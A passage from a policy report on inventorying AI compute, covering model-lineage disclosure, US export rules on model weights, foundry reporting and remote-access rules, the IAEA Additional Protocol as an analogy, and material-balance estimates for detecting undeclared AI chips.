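If the base model's compute is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would put the finished product above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, although the base alone would be below it. The estimate is too rough to establish that Cursor had a duty to notify anyone, since Robinson's "compute" may include failed experiments and other work that the guidelines leave out. The launch announcement did not include enough information to make even this rough estimate.

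Other suppliers remain unnamed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor says it is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, on the Colossus 2 cluster. That model should therefore inherit no compute from a base model, and Cursor has already named its compute provider.

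Cognition, which owns the rival coding tool Windsurf, disclosed a little more at launch than Cursor did. When it announced its model SWE-1.5 in 2025, it said it had started from a strong open-source model but did not name it. Outsiders have suggested a candidate, but an inventory should list the base as unnamed until Cognition or the base's developer confirms which model it is.

### Missing parents in public repositories

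Developers who publish their weights usually do so on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the base model but don't have to do so accurately. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) observe in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that most models there lack accurate documentation of their descent, so they reconstruct family trees from the weights instead. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights stay closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. The pattern of extreme values in the weights helps show which of two related models came first.

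Such a test can expose a false declaration only if the tester has both sets of weights. It would work on an open model with an undeclared parent. An outsider couldn't apply it to Composer 2, whose weights Cursor keeps private, but an inspector with access to them could.

Even when uploaders declare a parent model, other details can be wrong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the declared family trees of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, often against the terms of the parent's licence. Records of data suppliers are also unreliable. Longpre and colleagues (2023) audited training datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% and got it wrong for more than half. These studies cover open models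 and datasets, which are the easiest to check, and don't measure the error rate for commercial products.

### The American control on weights

For a while, US export rules controlled the transfer of models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the export-control list as ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN is a code that identifies which export controls apply to an item.) The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm. Each stronger open release could therefore have reduced the number of controlled models.

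For weights produced abroad on controlled chips, the rule text from the U.S. Department of Commerce also controlled fine-tuned or compressed versions, however little compute the changes took. A separate condition let approved data-center operators fine-tune a controlled model for foreign customers if this used no more than 25% of the original training operations. Cloud companies that helped train such a model for a customer headquartered outside a group of allied countries were supposed to treat this as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export it.

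The control would have given BIS only patchy records. BIS would have learned from licence applications who was sending a model to whom, but companies from the United States and the allied countries could mostly rely on an exception instead of a licence. The exception required customers' certificates to be filed for chips but not for model weights.

BIS never enforced any of it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply it. But the text was still in the published regulations when Miller & Chevalier (2026) reviewed them in mid-2026. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers removed ECCN 4E091, according to Holland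 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Under the same rule, an exporter may need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center if it has reason to know that one of the center's customers trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The exporter must obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to produce it for BIS. Chip exporters may therefore hold some records of who supplies models to Chinese companies, but BIS would see them only if it asked, and they would cover only customers of data centers that were buying chips.

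Without ECCN 4E091, a transfer of weights no longer needs a licence just because the model is powerful, so it leaves no licence record. The EU's notifications are the closest thing to an official list of large models. They include the provider and the training compute, but not the companies that bought the model or built products on it.

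## Reports from foundries, packagers and chip sellers

So few factories make AI chips that one accurate report from TSMC could cover more chips than reports from thousands of resellers and data centers.

The United States has required some reports from foundries since 2025. In the rule that introduced them, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS says it started with foundries because few can make controlled AI chips, and they can help check the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with. BIS wants to stop barred companies from getting AI chips through orders in someone else's name, as was suspected with Sophgo's order at TSMC. This is a narrower aim than taking an inventory of AI chips.

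### The foundry rule of January 2025

Before the rule, foundries relied heavily on customers' descriptions to decide whether a chip was controlled. BIS had told them to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it concluded that this warning missed too much. Some chips with fewer transistors are fast enough to be controlled, and a customer could order a die just below the limit and have an outside packager build it into a faster product. The foundry often couldn't check this itself, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and it can be hard to tell from the file how fast the finished chip will be.

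The rule therefore starts from a presumption. It applies when a foundry or an independent packager (OSAT) wants to export a logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with transistors that aren't flat. The company must treat the chip as a data-center AI chip of the most tightly controlled class, which has the code 3A090.a. The presumption is wrong for most of the chips it covers, since phones and laptops have used such processes for about a decade. A company can overcome it in three ways:

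- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- An approved packager does the work and makes the same attestation.

BIS's initial list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple, as well as Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of approved packagers has 24, including ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Officials from several agencies consider an applicant's ownership and its record of complying with export controls. Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

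Authorized designers haven't gone through this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and can't have an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. They must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would have ended 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told S&P Global that designers from allied countries could continue without worrying that their status would run out.

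The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. This way, it doesn't have to count transistors or trust the designer's figure. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and exceed it. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it would be far over the limit.

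The table shows which false claims each part of the rule could catch.

| What a customer might falsely claim | What the rule relies on instead |
|---|---|
| The chip is too slow to be controlled | The presumption, which applies whatever the customer says |
| The die is small, when several will share a package | A transistor count for the finished package |
| A packager has confirmed the count | An attestation from the foundry or a packager that BIS has vetted |
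| The designer has no link to a barred company | BIS's vetting, or a form about the designer's owners, managers and address |
| The order fits the designer's own business | A check of the order against the designer's size, and quarterly quantities |

#### What foundries report

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers, including chips presumed to be controlled. For each designer, the report lists a name, address and contact, along with the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025, and later ones are due about a month after each quarter ends.

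The foundry also attaches a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, including whether it lacks a website, shares managers with a blacklisted company, or is overpaying, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate further before going ahead. A competent front company can easily set up a website and a local phone number, but it would find it harder to explain why a firm with ten employees needs half a million processors.

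The form concerns the chip's designer, and a foundry may know little about what happens to the chip later. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the chips were genuine Nvidia products, and the false information was introduced when somebody bought the servers. TSMC could have filled in every form correctly without learning of the scheme.

Foundries don't have to report chips they make for approved designers, which is the biggest gap if the reports are used as an inventory. Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Amazon are all approved, so the quarterly reports leave out most AI chips. The reports will also shrink as BIS approves more designers. The exemption makes sense for catching front companies, because BIS already knows Nvidia, but it makes the reports nearly useless for counting production.

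#### Cost and trade secrets

Extending the reports to approved designers would probably take little work. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add 1,704 submissions a year, taking 385 hours in total, or under 14 minutes each. It also expected 375 more licence applications, at about half an hour each. These estimates seem low, since an engineer or lawyer could spend days resolving a suspicious answer. But even a hundred times BIS's combined estimate would be only about 30 full-time jobs across the industry. A foundry can also report how many chips it made for Nvidia without investigating the customer, because it has already billed Nvidia for them.

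Trade secrets are a more serious objection. The rule protects designs fairly well, because a foundry can calculate the transistor count without opening the design file. Quantities are harder to protect, because a competitor that saw a start-up's quarterly order could work out how the start-up's product was selling. Filing with BIS rather than in public reduces this risk, and the agency could publish industry totals without naming customers. But even a total could reveal information about a company that accounts for most of it, as Nvidia might.

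#### Eighteen months of doubt

The foundry rule soon lost part of its legal basis. Its presumption matters only if a controlled chip needs a licence for its destination, and the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China told BIS in a letter that this left unclear whether foundries such as TSMC could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. BIS doesn't publish the quarterly reports, so outsiders can't tell whether foundries kept filing them.

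### The rule of November 2026

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and fixes the foundry rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries and packagers now need a licence to send a controlled data-center chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

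The rule also withdraws the two attestation routes if the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country that already faced chip restrictions, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Suppose a Malaysian company designs a camera chip with 10 billion transistors, which nobody would use to train a model. Under the old rule, TSMC could package the chip, attest to its transistor count and ship it. Now either the Malaysian company needs BIS's approval or TSMC needs a licence.

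The change makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a shell company in Southeast Asia, but it will also hurt some legitimate businesses. Holland & Knight warn that designers of advanced chips in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so any that BIS hasn't approved face immediate disruption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports similar worries in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and the country's packagers, which had used the attestation route to handle orders from third countries quickly. Several of these companies, including Nepes and SFA Semicon, are on the approved list.

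#### Twelve million TPP

Another part of the rule, which has received most of the attention, covers data centers that rent computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that supplies these companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s.

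The threshold is low compared with those in earlier reporting schemes. The 8,000 H100s in the running example are more than ten times the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But only the compute a data center supplies to the restricted companies counts, so a site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 to a Chinese customer and the rest to others stays below the reporting threshold.

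The interim final rule adds together sites that share work over a network, which the revoked Biden plan did not do. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would still seem to fall below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for industry comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

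#### Who owns the customer

The exporter must also find out how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The exporter must also warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted customers needs BIS's permission. Information therefore passes up the supply chain, from the company renting out computing time to the company selling it chips.

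These checks go further than general US export rules. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) describes a separate rule, suspended until 10 January 2027, that would extend restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. It would cover a company in which two blacklisted shareholders held 30% and 20%, but not one in which a blacklisted company controlled the board and owned only 10%. The chip rule covers control as well as ownership, so a data center might have to identify a customer that the 50% rule would miss.

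Exporters keep the results in their own files and give them to BIS if asked. These records help an investigator who already suspects a particular data center, but they don't show how many chips it has.

#### Reports in exchange for an exemption

The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the same five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent. Exporters using the exemption must file a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

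If an American cloud company ordered 10,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia, the report would list 10,000 chips totalling 158 million TPP. If the buyer were Malaysian, the same shipment would normally need a licence, and BIS would have the application. Together, the reports and licence applications could cover most new lawful shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia. These records resemble the list of importers that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for, though BIS has no duty to share them with him.

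Neither rule produces a general count of chips made or held. Foundries don't report on approved designers, the monthly reports cover only American buyers in five countries, and a shipment from Nvidia to a data center in Texas requires no report. The reports also leave out chips already in Malaysia and chips that their owners have scrapped.

One condition for selling chips to China comes closer to requiring a sales total. Under licence terms from January 2026, published in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. BIS can't check this without knowing the American sales, so the seller has to count that product's sales at home as well as abroad. Extending this count to every AI chip and every country would go much further toward an inventory than adding questions to the customer form.

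### Relying on companies to come forward

BIS now says that its older rules already covered much of the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. On its reading, a chip can be "for" a Chinese company that uses most of a data center's computing power from abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the surprise of companies that had believed since 2023 that they could lawfully rent out computing time on chips they weren't allowed to sell. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke the rule to submit voluntary self-disclosures. Few companies are likely to report themselves for something they thought was legal.

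In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS relied too much on chip companies to comply voluntarily and lacked the resources to enforce its controls. The bureau's budget, about $191 million, had barely grown since 2010 after inflation. The staff wanted larger fines and regular outside reviews of companies' export-control plans. The rules issued since then make more of the reporting mandatory, but the companies still collect the information, and BIS still has to read the reports and follow up on the suspicious ones.

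The legal basis may also be weaker for data centers than for foundries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to consider providing computing power a service outside its export rules. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed that it be written. If a court struck down the controls on remote access, foundries' duties might well survive, since a foundry ships a physical product.

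### Registering new chips and tracing old ones

Researchers have proposed registering the chips themselves as well as checking customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines checks on training runs with monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that nobody can quietly build up a large stock of untracked chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. The Future of Life Institute's American version of the registry might have left out distributors.

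A register works best if it includes serial numbers. An official with such a register could have looked up the last reported owner of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai in minutes, instead of waiting days for Gigabyte to trace its own sale, and asked that owner where the rack was. A smuggler wouldn't report a transfer, but the last honest owner would have an incentive to report it, because otherwise it would have to explain the missing equipment.

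A register of new sales wouldn't cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubled every year and nobody scrapped any chips, those sold before the register began would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. The old chips would still work, though, and a country planning to break an agreement could stock up before the register opened.

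Governments can fill part of this gap with sales records that companies already have. US rules require exporters to keep records for five years, and BIS requested such records from Nvidia in the Megaspeed investigation. A systematic version of this request would require Nvidia, AMD and the server makers to hand over records of all their past AI chip sales, including quantities and buyers.

Getting access to old invoices would be quicker and cheaper than setting up a register, and sellers wrote most of them before any inventory gave them a reason to lie about quantities. But the invoices generally name only the first buyer, which can be a front company. Export rules also require sellers to keep records for only five years. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so exporters may start discarding their earliest records from late 2027. The rules don't cover sales inside the United States,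 where many of the largest buyers are, although companies keep those invoices for tax and accounting reasons. A government that wants both old and new chips in its inventory needs sales records for the chips already sold and a register for later ones. Neither shows where a chip is today, a gap that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to address.

### How nuclear inspectors came to ask the suppliers

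The case of Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only declared holdings. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and accounted for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones they had been inspecting.

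Much of what the programme used was missing from the IAEA's records. Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate ore, and the standard inspection agreement didn't require a state to report uranium at such an early stage of processing unless it crossed a border. Iraq also bought machine tools, special steel and components from European companies, often through fronts. The sellers had records of their own sales but no duty to send them to the IAEA.

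In February 1993 the IAEA's governing board endorsed a voluntary scheme for states to report trade in specified equipment, non-nuclear materials such as heavy water, and nuclear material that existing agreements didn't cover. A government with a secret programme would be unlikely to report its purchases, but the countries that sold to it might report their sales. The scheme could therefore expose a dishonest buyer, but only if the countries that supplied it reported their sales.

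The board approved a stronger instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. States that accept it must report on several stages of the supply chain:

- For uranium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore, they give locations, operating status and estimated annual capacity.
- For 15 listed activities, including making the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges, they describe where the work takes place and on what scale.
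- For exports of listed equipment, they report the item, quantity, date and intended location every quarter. The importing state must confirm the details if the IAEA asks.

Under the protocol, mines provide capacity figures rather than the detailed accounts required for reactor fuel. The equipment list leaves out most goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as many of the machine tools Iraq bought. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, but under the protocol the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the additional information, so they follow up on selected sites and contradictions. Managed access lets a state protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment. Chip companies could use the same arrangement.

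More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but no state has to. Iran applied one voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021. The IAEA then stopped receiving reports on Iranian centrifuge production and could no longer keep a continuous count of the centrifuges Iran had made. An inventory that depends on suppliers' reports can fall out of date within months if a government withdraws.

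For AI chips, foundries would take the place of the mines, while memory makers and packagers would take the place of the component makers. ASML's lithography machines would be the equivalent of the listed equipment. There would be fewer companies to watch, since the IAEA has to deal with mines and workshops in dozens of countries. But foundries would have to report AI chips separately, because most advanced wafers become ordinary products such as phone processors, whereas enriched uranium has few uses outside reactors and weapons.

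### Foundries beyond American reach

TSMC and Samsung comply with American rules partly because they depend on American tools and customers. China's SMIC has already lost access to much of that technology, so BIS has little left to threaten it with. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei, and only the Chinese government could order it to report them. Until it does, perhaps under a treaty, a count based on foundry reports would be less complete for China than for countries that worry Washington less.

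Reports from suppliers further upstream could at least limit the uncertainty, in the way that the Additional Protocol uses equipment exports. Suppose exporters' records show that a foundry has enough lithography machines to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. With the yields assumed for the batch of H100s (60 dies per wafer, 70% of dies working and 97% of packages surviving), it could make at most

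600,000 × 60 × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 24 million chips.

If only a tenth of the wafers went to AI chips, the total would be 2.4 million. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for an inventory, but it would rule out a claim of 50 million.

Memory makers' reports could narrow the range. If each chip needed 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the foundry's customers could get only 100 million gigabytes a year, they could finish at most 1.25 million chips, however many dies the foundry made. This limit would hold only while the memory came from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Once Chinese companies such as CXMT made it in large quantities, the memory would come from suppliers that don't report to BIS either.

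## Comparing production, sales and installed chips

To find undeclared chips, an official has to compare separate records of the same chips, such as factories' production records and data center operators' reports of the chips they run. These records all contain errors, so the comparison works only if more chips are missing than the errors could explain. An estimate of how many chips a country could have made isn't enough, because it doesn't show who has them.

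### What is left after the subtraction

A material balance is a single line of arithmetic:

unaccounted for = produced − installed − in transit or in stock − scrapped

Suppose an official has the following estimates for one type of chip. The errors are standard errors, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

| | Chips | Error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | ±3% | 30,000 |
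| Installed | 850,000 | ±4% | 34,000 |
| In transit or in stock | 60,000 | ±10% | 6,000 |
| Scrapped | 20,000 | ±25% | 5,000 |

The subtraction leaves 70,000 chips. If the four errors are unrelated, the standard error of the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(30,000² + 34,000² + 6,000² + 5,000²) ≈ 46,000.

The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Even if every chip were where its owner said, a gap of 70,000 or more would appear in about one in 16 such balances. The 95% range runs from roughly −20,000 to 160,000, so the figures are consistent with no hidden chips, but also with a hidden stock twenty times the size of the 8,000-chip batch. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two largest numbers. A perfect count of scrapped chips would reduce the standard error by less than 300 chips.

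This balance would give a 95% chance of detecting a hidden stock, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, only if the stock exceeded 3.3 standard errors, or about 150,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller calculated that a 1% error in the yearly balance at a large plutonium plant then planned in Japan could hide almost 250 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on seals, cameras and measurements during processing.

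The formula works only if the count starts with the first chip ever made. If it starts later, the official has to add the opening stock. For example, Epoch AI calculates from the annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, that the company made about 25,000 chips of all kinds in 2024 and sold about 38,900. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436. Over the two years it sold about 3,700 more chips than it made, so some must have come from earlier stock. Epoch AI attributes the excess of sales over production in 2024 to cheap chips for small devices, but the production figure includes those too, so older stock seems a better explanation.

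### Matching serial numbers

Serial numbers let the official replace the two big estimates with lists. If makers report the serial number of every chip they produce and holders report those of the chips they have, a computer can match the lists and identify the chips that no holder has reported. If the production list is exact and the errors fall to 0.2% for installed chips, 1% for those in transit or in stock and 5% for scrapped ones, the standard error drops from 46,000 chips to about 2,100. A gap of 70,000 chips is then unmistakable, and the smallest stock that the official could reliably detect falls from 150,000 chips to about 7,000.

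Each leftover number also identifies a particular chip, so the official can ask the first buyer where that chip went. A number that appears at two sites means there is a double count or a false entry. But a company could sell a chip and keep declaring it, and the lists would still match if the new owner reported nothing.

### Estimating production from outside

No public estimate of AI chip production is accurate to 3%. The usual 90% interval in Epoch AI's sales data corresponds to a standard error of around 25%. If the production estimate had an error that large, the gap of 70,000 would be less than a third of a standard error. The total for all chips is probably more accurate than the estimate for one model in one quarter, because some errors cancel.

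For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports for AI computing products, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It splits this among chip generations using executives' remarks, then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip. The resulting chip count depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI's figures imply about $126 billion of Hopper revenue outside China, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

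Companies have occasionally published totals against which outsiders can test such estimates:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, outside China | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

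The errors for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips partly cancel, so the combined estimate is only 2% low. Measured in computing power, it is about 7% low, because a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as a Hopper.

Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's total number of Trainium2 chips from two data centers built for Anthropic, which it believed held about a million, by guessing what share of the total they represented. When Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million chips "landed", Epoch AI adopted that figure. This was reasonable, but Epoch AI's estimate can no longer serve as an independent check on Amazon's figure. "Landed" could also mean either delivered or running.

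Google doesn't publish what it pays for its TPUs, so Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, Google's design partner, to estimate that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. It estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and allowing for Broadcom's profit. For the newest TPU of that year, this gives about $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

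Estimates differ most for Huawei. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Ascend processors, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, its figure excludes processors with foreign parts, such as the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, and the two estimates differ mainly in which suppliers they count.

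All these estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI omits some designers, including Meta and Microsoft with their in-house chips, but thinks they account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

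### Memory and packaging as a check

The supply of memory and packaging limits how many AI chips can be sold, and Epoch AI uses this limit to test its sales estimates. It multiplies its sales estimate for each type of chip by the memory and packaging that one chip needs, adds an allowance for failed packages, and compares the result with estimates of total memory and packaging supply.

Based on sales estimates, the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon would have used 99% of TSMC's estimated CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025. If the sales estimates had been 10% higher, the chips would have needed more capacity than TSMC was thought to have. By the end of the year, the four companies' share had fallen to 84%, so comparing sales with capacity would have allowed a larger overestimate. The comparison also depends on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity, which range from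 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

The leftover supply can be more informative than the total. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies' chips accounted for only about 62% of high-bandwidth memory by value. Epoch AI links the other 38% to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments could supply up to 875,000 processors that a count of finished chips at the time would have missed.

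Epoch AI warns that the leftover also includes other designers' purchases, unused capacity and errors in its own estimates. It is more confident in the yearly figures than in the quarterly ones. For 2025 as a whole, it puts the chance that its estimated demand exceeds total supply at about 5% for memory and practically zero for packaging.

### Chips in warehouses

In the illustrative balance, 6% of the chips were in transit or in stock. The real share can be higher. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China, where it was waiting for permission to sell them. Earlier, the American restrictions of April 2025 had left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower chip it made for the Chinese market. An official who knew how many wafers TSMC had processed but didn't know about these unsold chips would have thought that hundreds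 of thousands of chips were missing.

Nvidia reports its inventory in dollars, valued at production cost, so outsiders have to convert it to chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs about $3,480 to produce, which would put the inventory value of 700,000 H200s at about $2.4 billion. Dividing that value by a selling price of $30,000 instead would give only about 80,000 chips.

Chips also sit unused for a time after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that buyers took delivery of more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If buyers typically switch chips on three months after delivery, at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents were idle at the end of the year, an eighth of the total sold by then. Those chips would appear in sales figures but not in a survey of working data centers.

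### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

To complete the balance, the official needs a count of installed chips that doesn't come from the sellers. Epoch AI's ownership data can't provide one, because Epoch AI produces it by dividing its own sales estimates among owners. Nvidia says around half of its data-center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI splits this share among them using analysts' figures, checks the result against each company's capital spending, and puts whatever it can't assign under "Other". The owners' chips, including "Other", therefore always add up to the total sold, so subtracting them from that total would leave zero even if some chips were hidden.

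How the chips are divided among owners is uncertain too. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had planned to buy 340,000 and never confirmed how many it got. Epoch AI thinks the most important group in the "Other" category is probably "neoclouds", smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Adding developers' reports to cloud providers' reports would therefore count many chips twice. At Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. If each company reported the site's 200,000 H100-equivalents, the inventory would show 400,000. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of them back, which can also lead to double counting. An inventory can avoid this by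 recording one owner for each chip and listing the user in a separate column that is left out of the total.

Chips can be counted twice if "GPU" means a die rather than a package. Nvidia's chief executive showed a slide that put the Blackwell total at 6 million GPUs, counting the two dies in each package separately. Someone who compared that figure with 3 million installed packages would wrongly conclude that half the GPUs were missing.

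### Looking for data centers

Data centers themselves provide better evidence of how many chips are installed. Epoch AI looks for large AI data centers in the news and satellite images, then uses permits and company statements to estimate their power and computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, at a time when roughly 15 million had been delivered worldwide. Most of the other 12.5 million were presumably in smaller data centers, in other countries or awaiting installation, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that chips were hidden.

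These estimates are rougher than the 4% in the illustrative balance. For a single site, Epoch AI is generally 80% confident that its estimate is within a factor of 1.5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies. That makes both sets of estimates harder for others to check.

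Power data is most useful for estimating what is installed at very large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, lists Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It uses about a million Trainium2 chips, which are slower than H100s, so each accounts for only about 1.1 kilowatts. Applying the Colossus ratio to New Carlisle would give about the right computing power but undercount the chips by about 30%.

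The 70,000 hidden H100s in the illustrative balance would need only 98 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each. A 10% error in the power estimate for a single one-gigawatt site would be enough to hide them. Their owner could also spread them over 20 buildings of 5 megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary data centers from above. A utility's records would narrow the search, but a site with its own gas turbines might hardly appear in them. The capacity of a power connection shows only how much electricity a site could use, which may be far more than its chips draw.

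### Two reports of one sale

Paired reports let an official check a single transfer, without knowing any totals, by comparing the seller's report with the buyer's. In the running example, Nvidia reports selling 10,000 H100s to the distributor. If the distributor reports buying only 8,000, the official can see the mismatch. If it truthfully reports 10,000 and lists both its customers, the sale of 2,000 chips has no matching report from the buyer, and the official knows which customer to investigate.

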